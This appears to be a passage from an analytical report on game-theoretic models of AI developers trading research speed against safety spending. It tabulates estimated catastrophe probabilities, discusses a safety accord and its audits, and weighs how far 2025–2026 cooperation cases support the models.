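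| What the three developers do | Share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race, with 5% for safety | 50% | 75% |
| All race, with 10% for safety | 59% | 68% |
| All race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| One limits its research to 10% and the others race | 10% for one, 46% for each rival | 68% |
| All limit their research to 10% | 10% | 52% |

If developers devoted five times as much of their computing power to safety, they would reduce the danger almost as much as if they limited research to 10 percent. Audits could therefore help a great deal if they led to an increase that large, but the accord does not require any particular safety budget. The probability of catastrophe would fall further, to about 46 percent by Gan's formulas, if developers kept their original pace after the increase.

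The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. In the row with 25 percent for safety, developers put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers, because serving customers adds nothing to their payoff in the model. Real developers need revenue, so they would speed up less.

Gan's model also leaves out how audits work in practice. An auditor might find a serious problem and persuade a company to delay its next model. Audits could also make a later pacing agreement easier to check, although the accord does not require companies to publish the results or show them to competitors. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own pace.

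### Cooperation on safety came first

The models and experiments suggest that developers would share safety findings before they agreed to slow down, because a developer loses little by sharing a warning but would be tempted to cheat on a limit on research.

| Date | Case | Shared results | Agreed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Yes, on safety | No |
| August 2025 | Joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, on safety | No |
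| April 2026 | Project Glasswing | Some, on software security | No |
| September 2026 | Talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Probably, on safety | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Separate promises to admit evaluators | No | No |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Possibly, through regular meetings | Basic safety controls, not research speed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No |

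The order of events fits the prediction, but it also fits other explanations. Sharing safety findings is mostly lawful, while a joint slowdown might not be, so companies with cautious lawyers would also have started with sharing. The demand for a slowdown is also more recent, so developers may have shared safety work first because they wanted it first. Amodei writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

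Even without these alternatives, the order would be weak evidence for the models. If someone gives a 50 percent chance that the models are right about which type of cooperation comes first, and a 50 percent chance that they are useless and either type is equally likely to come first, then seeing safety work come first should raise that person's confidence in the models only to 67 percent. The seven cases are not seven separate tests, because most involve the same few companies and four date from the three months after the Hugging Face attack became widely known.

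The public record also would not include a secret pacing agreement, and it does not show whether shared safety work has led developers to do less of their own.
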